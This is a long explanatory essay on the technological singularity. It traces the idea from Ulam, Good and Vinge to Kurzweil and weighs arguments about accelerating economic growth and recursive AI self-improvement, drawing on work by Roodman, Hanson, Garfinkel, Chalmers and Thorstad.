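# The technological singularity: what is predicted for this century and how far to believe it

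## What "the singularity" means and what is claimed for this century

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event or period in which technological progress, above all in artificial intelligence (AI), speeds up so much that human life changes beyond recognition. People who expect a singularity usually expect it this century. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) reported that a growing number of scientists, philosophers and forecasters placed it before 2050 and thought it might change human nature as well as civilisation. Many who expect a singularity also expect the change to be for the better.

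In 2026 some leaders of AI companies began to say that the singularity had already started. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said so in July, and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund the same in October. But Altman also described the transition as part of a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, and under some definitions such a curve contains no singularity.

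### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" first appears in this sense in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of one of the founders of game theory and of computing, who died in February 1957. Ulam, a friend of 25 years, recalled in one sentence a conversation about accelerating technology and changing ways of life, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on as before. Later writers often quote the words as von Neumann's own, but Ulam was paraphrasing and did not say who had used the word.

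Eden and colleagues say the American writer Henry Adams was probably the first person to describe a technological singularity. In 1904 Adams measured technological progress by how much coal society burned and proposed a formula for its acceleration. In 1909 he drew history as a curve approaching a vertical line.

I. J. Good, a British statistician, gave the idea its most familiar form. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His hopes for it depended on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to control it.

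Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. By his own account, which SF Dictionary's *Singularity* reprints, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he published a short piece about it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He wrote there that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history reaches a transition as hard to see through as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". This mattered to him as a novelist because a writer who wanted to set an intelligible story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

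Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) listed four ways to get greater-than-human intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to have been thinking of ordinary progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he argued, the world would only get more new technology than it could absorb.

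The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word famous and changed its meaning again. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. In this version, people would merge with the machines rather than face them from outside, and by the end of the century the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times as powerful as the unaided brain. Kurzweil kept to this view in a 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI*. *The Prophet*, a review of the sequel in The New Republic, describes the humanlike thinking machine as a step toward Kurzweil's end point, the fusion of biological and silicon intelligence.

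### Three ideas under one name

By then the word covered several ideas with little logical connection. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

The core claim of *accelerating change* is that advances in technology speed up further advances. Change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago, so people who expect the coming decades to resemble past ones will be surprised. The strong claim is that change follows curves smooth enough for forecasters to date inventions in advance. Someone can believe in acceleration without having a view about superhuman minds. Alvin and Heidi Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* (1970), are an example. Eden and colleagues recount that the Tofflers observed that the output of advanced societies doubled every 15 years and that the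 doubling times were shrinking, and they expected a break in history bigger than the industrial revolution. They thought the cause would be a move from factories to knowledge as the source of wealth, so their argument does not depend on superhuman intelligence being possible.

The *event horizon* school starts from the fact that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far. It holds that once something smarter does the work, the future will differ in kind. The strong version of this claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because anyone who could foresee a greater mind's moves would have to be at least as clever. Yudkowsky gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, whose moves could be predicted only by someone who played at its level. The philosopher David Roden, who contributed to the volume that Eden and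 colleagues edited, worries that superintelligent beings, artificial or biological, may behave in ways that nobody could predict from how they evolved. None of this requires rapid progress, and Roden's worry would stand even if progress had been slow and steady until such beings appeared and had stopped afterwards.

The *intelligence explosion* is Good's idea. Intelligence produces technology, and technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and produces superintelligence before it meets any physical limit. Good's argument does not depend on the other two schools. It starts from what one machine could do and uses no historical curve. He also supposed that a docile machine could explain how to control it, which a believer in the event horizon would not say. Vinge disagreed with Good about control,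 arguing that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. His example was a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware capacity about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Anyone who makes that forecast claims to know what smarter minds will do, which contradicts the event horizon claim, and assumes that those minds will not speed up the doubling, which contradicts the intelligence explosion claim. Kurzweil comes close to this in his epilogue, where he puts the capacity of civilisation in 2099 at 10⁶⁰ calculations per second. He grants that seeing past the horizon is hard, but answers that physicists draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one.

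Another distinction, which applies to all of these, is between a singularity of machines and a singularity of enhanced humans (Eden, 2016, *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*). Writers often picture the first as a threat to human existence, and usually picture the second as a victory over disease, ageing and hunger. People who disagree about whether the singularity will be good may just be thinking of different events.

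### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

Testing these claims requires stating them in a common form. Eden and colleagues found two features in every account, acceleration and discontinuity. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) divides their definition into three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this accelerating growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Each school specifies these parts differently.

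| School | Quantity | How it grows | Break in history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology or output, for instance computations per second per dollar | Exponentially, perhaps with shrinking doubling times | Change outruns the people living through it |
| Event horizon | Intelligence of the cleverest minds on Earth | Roughly flat for 100,000 years, then past the human level | Human models of the future stop working |
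| Intelligence explosion | General intelligence of self-improving machines | Hyperbolically, in the most common models | Machines far beyond humans decide what happens to humanity |

The event horizon fits the form badly because it depends on the quantity crossing a threshold, and hardly at all on the shape of the curve before or after.

Someone can deny the break in history and accept everything else. Eden gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and the coming of superintelligence but sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank this step above earlier steps in the growth of complexity. In 2016 Eden also made superintelligence a separate condition, which would seem to rule out the Tofflers, though he continues to cite them.

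Thorstad's own scepticism is about the growth in machine intelligence, which would have to keep accelerating until machines far surpassed humans. Some advocates set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. The philosopher David Chalmers has considered a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage every year, so the doubling time stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

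An exponential quantity and a hyperbolic one can both start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years. After *t* years, the exponential quantity is 2^(*t*/10) and the hyperbolic quantity is *x* = 20/(20 − *t*). The hyperbolic quantity's growth rate is *x*/20 a year, which is 5% at the start, 10% when *x* reaches 2, and 50% when *x* reaches 10. Its doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into the first 20 years.

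| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 3.97 | 200 |
| 20 | 4 | no value (division by zero) |
| 100 | 1,024 | −0.25 (nonsense) |

The hyperbolic formula becomes infinite at year 20, its mathematical singularity. Computing power and population have to stay finite, so the formula must stop describing them before then, and it can't be used to predict what happens next. Growth may slow, collapse, or settle into some other pattern. *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) treats such a date as a sign of a coming change of regime. One of its cases is world population, which becomes infinite in 2026 under a well-known formula. Falling fertility had made a change of regime look inevitable long before that year.

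Exponential growth has no such date. It has no natural moment of take-off either, since the "knee" that Kurzweil marks on his graph moves when someone rescales the axes. Getting a date from an exponential curve therefore requires a threshold chosen on other grounds. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how Kurzweil arrived at 2045, and concludes that his threshold appears to be a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society.

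In his first chapter, Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would remain finite but become so steep that they look vertical. For some trends, such as the price-performance of computing, he claims "double" exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, but this too is finite at every date. In the epilogue, he put the capacity of the universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, though he speculated about colonising other universes to exceed that limit. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he told a critic that infinity was not relevant and agreed that exponential growth is smooth. The discontinuity in his account is therefore a matter of perspective. He more or less says that events will look like a rupture to biological humans who have not enhanced themselves.

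How quickly intelligence would grow depends heavily on the assumed curve. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold if it grew at 2% a year, but 20 years if it doubled every two years. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Exponential growth is "accelerating" only in the sense that the yearly increase gets bigger. The yearly percentage stays the same, so a long record of exponential growth is no evidence for a curve like Bostrom's.

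### Human-level AI, superintelligence and self-improvement

People often say "singularity" when they mean something that might lead to one, such as human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly what a human mind can do. AI Impacts notes that Kurzweil distinguished the two. He expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which means passing for a human in conversation, and that the singularity would come about 16 years later.

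Superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every field, however it arose and whatever it does next. This level of ability is ambiguous, because a mind can exceed ours in speed or in kind. Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weakly" superhuman and thought most speculation stopped there. He doubted that speed alone would get very far, since a dog's mind could run for a thousand years without reaching a human insight.

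Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which in turn help to build even better ones. This process does not have to lead to explosive growth. Suppose that each improvement makes possible, on average, half of another improvement of the same size. One improvement then yields 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 in total, and progress stops unless people keep adding improvements of their own. If each improvement makes possible exactly one more, and every round takes equally long, progress continues at a steady pace. Growth is explosive only when the average is above one, and Yudkowsky included that condition in the strong claim. Proof that AI is helping to build AI would therefore show that the loop exists, but its strength would still have to be measured.

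### One prediction, three claims

The popular prediction combines three claims that need different evidence: that technology will transform the human condition, that this will happen this century, and that people will be glad of it.

Someone could be certain that a transformation on this scale will happen but expect it in 2300 rather than by about 2100, because the date is a separate question about speed. Whether the transformation happens at all depends on growth and its limits, and on whether more intelligence or more technology is enough to remake human life.

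The claim that the singularity will be good is about what the new minds, or the people who control them, would want, and growth curves are not evidence about that. Vinge thought the singularity would come if it was possible at all, but he counted human extinction among the possible results. Kurzweil called the coming epoch "neither utopian nor dystopian" and two pages later promised that people would live as long as they wanted. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that pessimists also make an assumption about motives. To argue that superintelligence would be dangerous, they have to assume that intelligence does not bring benevolence with it, while a Kantian tradition holds that better reasoning goes with better morals.

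The whole prediction is also less likely than any of its parts. Someone might give a transformation a 60% chance of ever happening, a 60% chance of arriving by 2100 if it happens, and a 60% chance of being good if it arrives by then. The chance of all three, which is the popular prediction, would then be about 22%.

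## The argument from the long acceleration of human history

For most of the past 12,000 years the world economy grew so slowly that nobody would have noticed the growth within a lifetime. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates that the world's annual output was $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019. At that speed the whole rise since 10,000 BCE would have taken less than 300 years instead of about 12,000.

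Some people expect a singularity because they expect this speeding up to continue. Their argument has four steps:

1. Growth has sped up over thousands of years.
2. The cause was a feedback loop. More people had more ideas, and better ideas fed more people.
3. The loop still works, or something can restore it.
4. Growth will therefore speed up again, far beyond today's rates.

The arithmetic above shows that growth has sped up, and it would do so even if the figure for 10,000 BCE were wrong by a factor of ten. The disputes are about the pattern of the acceleration and whether its cause is still operating.

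### The formula that ran out in November 2026

The best-known version of the argument is a formula for world population. Heinz von Foerster, who studied self-regulating systems at the University of Illinois, published it with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot in *Science* in November 1960.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets larger, because its members compete for food, and this works well for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be different. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming the hazards of nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, and fitted the resulting curve to their 24 estimates:

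*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. This is hyperbolic growth, and because the exponent is close to 1, the growth rate is nearly proportional to the population. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%.

The formula divides by zero at 2026.87, which is its mathematical singularity. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so the data could not identify the year, let alone the day. The decimal 0.87 corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November 2026 was both a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out the birthday in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and calls the date a joke.

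The formula gives these values for the start of each year, next to the actual population:

| Year | Formula | Actual | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2016 | 16.9 billion | 7.5 billion | 9.1% |

For more than thirty years, the formula's population estimates were, if anything, too low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula started to become less accurate in about 1993.

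The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. It peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language companion to the technical paper. Under the formula, growth should have reached 2.1% only at the end of 1979 and risen every year after that. So from 1980 at the latest the population was growing too slowly, but the lead it had built up in the 1960s hid the shortfall for more than a decade. The formula fails even at the far end of its margin of error. If the singularity is moved to 2032 and the other numbers stay the same, there should still have been about 33 billion people in November 2026.

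The formula failed because people had fewer children. In the United Nations figures that Roodman uses, women had an average of 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. No famine was large enough to explain the decline, and there was no shortage of space.

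Von Foerster probably did not expect the date to prove correct. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with him, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the prediction was a tongue-in-cheek way to show that such growth could not last and that people should curb it before the planet's limits did. The 1960 paper supports this reading. It ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, to bring the average family down to a little over two children, a size that families have since almost reached without one.

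The mistake was therefore to assume that the growth rate would keep rising with population, and it would be unfair to count the date itself as a failed prophecy. The curve fitted nearly 2,000 years of data but went wrong within about two decades of publication, because people changed their behaviour in a way the data had given no sign of.

### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster had only a loose explanation for why larger populations should grow faster. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an economic one. Only one farmer can use a particular plough at a time, but any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough. A larger population has more ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

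Kremer added an assumption from Thomas Malthus, that for most of history the population grew until there was only just enough food to go round. Under this assumption, better technology led to more people but left living standards about the same. If technology improves at a rate proportional to the population, and the population keeps pace with technology, the population's growth rate must be proportional to its size. Kremer's assumptions therefore lead to von Foerster's formula and offer an explanation for it.

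Kremer tested it on population estimates that go back a million years. Roodman reports that for the data up to 1960, Kremer got an exponent of 1.22, where 1 would mean exact proportionality. Kremer also compared societies that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age, including those of the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The societies that started with more people had faster technological change and population growth. This second test has the advantage that it doesn't rely on the dates and sizes in one long series. But it compares only a handful of places, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

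Roodman gives an example of how the loop speeds up. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills would double output, and technology that is twice as good doubles it again, so output is now 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Output grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

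Standard growth theory avoids this result by assumption. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, which economists still teach, technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of how rich the society is. If some output instead goes into improving technology, growth is steady only if the model's parameters balance exactly. This makes it harder to dismiss acceleration as a trick of curve-fitting, though it doesn't show which parameter values are right for the present day. Roodman also describes an earlier model by the demographer Ronald Lee in which population and technology can grow ever faster without reaching a mathematical singularity.

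### A series of jumps

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as a few long periods of steady growth with jumps between them, rather than as a single curve. Each period, or "mode", grows exponentially, and a faster mode eventually overtakes the one before.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before |
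|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

If another jump came and was as large as either of the last two, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson suggested that a new growth mode might be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, which would explain why farming and industry did not start earlier.

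The model fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But the model also has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better. The forecast is based on two past jumps and the assumption that a third would resemble them.

Hanson was less confident about when the jump would come. By one way of counting, if the industrial era lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. Other ways gave 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. He also fitted the model to data that stopped in 1900. It predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, but actual growth was 37-fold. The doubling time was almost the same as with the full data, but the date of the transition to industry moved by 40 years.

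The model has done badly so far in the years since then. It put the economy in the middle of a slow transition to industry, with the doubling time falling from about 15 years to 6.3, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

Hanson later gave a slower version of the forecast. In a 2008 article that Econlib (2008) quotes, he expected growth to speed up by a factor of 60 to 250, so that a world economy that doubled every 15 years would take between a week and a month to double. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. Either range would be a greater change than the industrial revolution, but the gap between them shows how rough these estimates are.

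### Roodman's random histories

Roodman went back to a single curve but allowed for chance. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions push growth up or down, and a shock in one century affects every later one. His equation, with technical details left out, is:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B* + *δ* + random shocks

Here *y* is world output, *s* reflects how much of it people invest and how well, and *δ* accounts for things wearing out or being forgotten. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero and hyperbolic if *B* is above zero. In von Foerster's and Kremer's versions, *B* is close to 1.

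With data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman's preferred estimate of *B* was 0.55, which means that the growth rate rises by about 46% each time output doubles. He then simulated thousands of possible histories. In the median one, output goes to infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that it never does so was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure assumes the equation is right, and Roodman does not believe it is. He reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could take off or collapse. When he added exhaustible natural resources to the model, output shot up and then crashed.

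He also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given year and comparing its forecast with what happened. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulated histories. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data by then included the early industrial revolution. Since 1960, growth has been slower than the model predicts. If the model were right, its errors would be scattered at random, but they come in runs, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a real break and that something else has changed since.

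The recent errors are large. A smooth curve with Roodman's exponent that ends in 2047 implies world economic growth of 6.5% a year in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026, but actual growth averaged 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. The median date was 2031 when Roodman stopped the data in 2000, so adding nineteen years of history pushed it back by sixteen years. The same method gives 2175 when applied to population instead of output. It breaks down when applied to output per person, with the median simulated history reaching infinity before 6600 BCE.

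### How much the ancient figures can bear

All these curves depend on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the sources and concluded that most of the estimates are extremely unreliable. Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE appear to come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. The better-grounded data, some of it from archaeology, conflict at least weakly with a steady hyperbolic trend. Garfinkel thinks growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but that the speed-up could just as well have been a one-off change.

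A modest error in one population estimate can make a slowdown look like acceleration. Kremer's series, which Charles Jones (1999) reused in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, puts world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE and 170 million in 1 CE. The usual figure for 1500 is 425 million. On these numbers, growth averaged 0.037% a year before 1 CE and 0.061% a year from then to 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the population in 1 CE was really 255 million, one and a half times as large, the rates become 0.042% and 0.034%, which means growth slowed.

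Roodman had tested his result by cutting the earliest output figures to about a third, and then by nearly tripling them, with smaller changes to later ones. The median date moved only to 2050 in the first test and 2043 in the second. These tests don't answer Garfinkel, though, because each shifts all the ancient figures in the same direction and leaves the pattern among them largely unchanged.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE were too noisy to use, but thought that discarding them removed evidence on both sides. The remaining evidence is of rapid acceleration after 1500, where the data are good, and slow growth at some point long before. Christiano considered continuous acceleration with random noise the simpler explanation, since a model with separate jumps needs more adjustable numbers. Holden Karnofsky took a similar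 view in *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, calling the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration.

Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to size (*B* = 1), although any *B* above zero leads to a singularity. He added that a series of jumps would also lead to one if each new growth mode came sooner and grew faster than the last. But he found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are over.

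Garfinkel's criticism seriously weakens any forecast that extends a smooth trend, because there may not have been one. It is a weaker objection to the general idea that growth rates can jump. If the industrial revolution was a one-off, its cause matters more than the shape of the growth curve, and another jump would need its own cause.

### Kurzweil's milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil's *law of accelerating returns* extends the pattern beyond population and output. In his account, evolution uses what it made at one stage to make the next stage faster. DNA recorded successful designs, brains allowed learning within a lifetime, and people now use computers to design better ones. Methods that work well also attract more resources, which speeds progress further. Kurzweil concluded in 2001 that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at that year's rate.

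Part of his evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line that heads towards the present.

Critics say that Kurzweil picked the milestones by hand, and hand-picking can produce a straight line by itself. Suppose someone lists one great event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, and so on down to ten. The gap before the next event is always nine-tenths of the event's age, so plotting the gaps against the ages gives a straight line. Someone who chose events the same way in 1500 would have got the same line, and it would have pointed to 1500. People remember recent history in more detail, so almost any list of important events gets denser towards the time of writing.

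Kurzweil answered by plotting fifteen lists of events from other sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This makes it less likely that he chose events to suit his theory. But modern people wrote all the lists, so the lists could share a bias towards the present. His figures for the cost of computing are better evidence because they measure one thing throughout, though they cover only one technology.

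The physicist Theodore Modis makes a different objection in a chapter of the volume edited by Eden and colleagues. He argues that growth in nature, including the growth of complexity, follows S-curves, which look exponential at first and then level off. In the standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling still grows at 99% of its original rate, and one at 10% still grows at 90%, so nobody with noisy data could tell that there was a ceiling.

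Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but says that a new one takes over when the old one levels off, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. The past can't settle this, because a long run of successful replacements doesn't guarantee another. Modis's objection gives a good reason to expect a ceiling somewhere, but the early part of the curve contains very little information about how high it is.

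### The slowdown and the missing children

The world economy's growth rate has fallen since the 1960s. A passage quoted in *Hyperbolic growth* puts it at about 6% in 1965 and about 3.5% after the economy had doubled three times, and calls the slowdown apparently unprecedented in economic history. In every hyperbolic model, an economy eight times as large should grow faster.

Growth may not even be exponential. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that total factor productivity rises by roughly constant amounts. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. If it goes from 100 to 102 to 104, the economy keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

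In Kremer's feedback loop, more output led to more people. That no longer happens, which may be why growth slowed. One explanation for the change, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that the better technology produced by the loop raised the demand for educated workers, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each.

Charles Jones's 1999 model covered the thousands of years in which technology and population rose while living standards hardly did. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), he asked what happens when population falls. A smaller population has fewer ideas, so the loop between population and technology runs backwards. Suppose productivity now grows by 2% a year, its growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, and that number shrinks by 1% a year. Growth is then 2% this year, 1.98% next year, and so on. Because these rates add up to a finite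 total, productivity levels off at about 7.4 times its present value. If ideas also get harder to find, it levels off sooner.

### Putting AI workers in place of people

The usual reply is that ideas need researchers, but researchers don't have to be people. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, writes that the singularity was cancelled when population growth fell, because societies could no longer turn extra wealth into extra people. AI might revive the singularity by letting societies turn wealth directly into researchers.

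Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts this argument in terms of growth theory. For 10,000 years, societies could use their output to get more labour, capital and technology, which raised output further. Once people stopped having more children as they got richer, extra output no longer increased labour, which would explain why growth per person in the leading economies has been steady for 150 years. If AI systems could do the work of people, extra output could increase labour again. Davidson asks whether this could bring "explosive growth", meaning more than 30% a year, by 2100.

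This is the strongest form of the argument because it explains both the long acceleration and the recent slowdown, and identifies a way the slowdown could end. History can support the claim that more researchers produced more ideas, but no past economy manufactured its researchers. Whether AI can fill the gap therefore has to be judged from evidence about AI.

The reply depends first on AI taking over nearly all the work, not just most of it. If people still had to do a tenth of the work on each new idea at their old speed, research could become at most ten times faster, however many AI workers there were. That would be an enormous gain, but it would happen only once, and growth would not keep speeding up.

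The chips and electricity for AI workers also have to be cheap enough that extra output can pay for many more workers, and someone has to choose to spend it that way. Under Malthusian conditions nobody had to plan population growth, because a better harvest kept more children alive. Companies and governments might instead spend the extra output on consumption, much as families chose to have fewer children.

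Finally, the new researchers have to find ideas faster than ideas get harder to find. Roodman's estimates suggest that the two roughly cancelled out on average over 12,000 years, and that growth in the other inputs caused the acceleration. He acknowledges that ideas may have become harder to find in the last 50 years. If that continues, the number of AI researchers would have to keep growing just to hold progress steady, and grow even faster to speed it up.

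## The argument from machines that improve themselves

If machines design better machines, progress can speed up without population growth, as Good suggested in 1965. The case for this depends on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research, rather than on guesses about how many people lived in 10,000 BCE. Researchers have only recently begun to measure this effect.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

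Good's first premise is that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, which follows from his definition of such a machine. He concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but this doesn't follow from the premise, because the gains may shrink from one machine to the next until progress almost stops.

Chalmers set out a fuller version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010):

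1. There will be AI, meaning machines about as intelligent as people.
2. If there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+, meaning machines more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon afterwards be AI++, meaning machines as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

It follows that there will be AI++. Each premise includes an exception for what Chalmers called defeaters, such as a disaster or a decision to stop.

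The third premise needs an assumption that rules out shrinking gains. Chalmers used the *proportionality thesis*, which says that a given increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. At 10% a round, a hundredfold increase takes 49 rounds. Those rounds would take about twelve years at three months each, or less than a year at a week each, so whether the increase comes "soon afterwards" depends on the length of a round as well as the size of the gain.

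To support the proportionality thesis, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their abilities was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that the comparison samples a single moment, at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make. He also argues that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both replies seem right, and they leave the thesis with very little support. But Chalmers only needs it to hold for long enough to get from AI+ to AI++.

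### Where the loop could stall

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. His objections are to the growth that would have to follow.

One objection to the proportionality thesis is that good ideas get harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but crop yields grew more slowly. Thorstad argues that using machines as researchers wouldn't remove the difficulty, because it comes from the problems and not from the people who work on them.

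His example from computing supports the objection but also shows its limit. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen. Moore's law continued because the industry added enough researchers and money to make up for the fall. The chip industry had to get those researchers from outside, whereas each advance in a self-improving system would add to the system's own supply of research. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out therefore depends on whether that supply grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

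Bottlenecks are a reason to doubt the words "soon afterwards" in Chalmers's second and third premises. Better hardware requires someone to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity, and Thorstad doubts that all of this could become thousands of times faster. A single necessary step that stayed slow would hold back the whole loop. This objection is strong for hardware but weaker for the route that Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider most important in the near term. On that route, AI systems improve only software, such as training methods, data and code, and the improved systems immediately continue the work on existing chips. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

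Physics limits how far the loop could go. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly makes chips harder to cool. Nobody disputes that there is a ceiling, but Chalmers's third premise fails only if the ceiling is below AI++. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several ceilings that an explosion might reach long before the limits of intelligence itself. For instance, the best possible neural network might be far less capable than the best possible program of some other kind.

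Thorstad's last objection is that fast growth in hardware has produced slow growth in performance. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each case, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. He adds that if intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which few people would believe.

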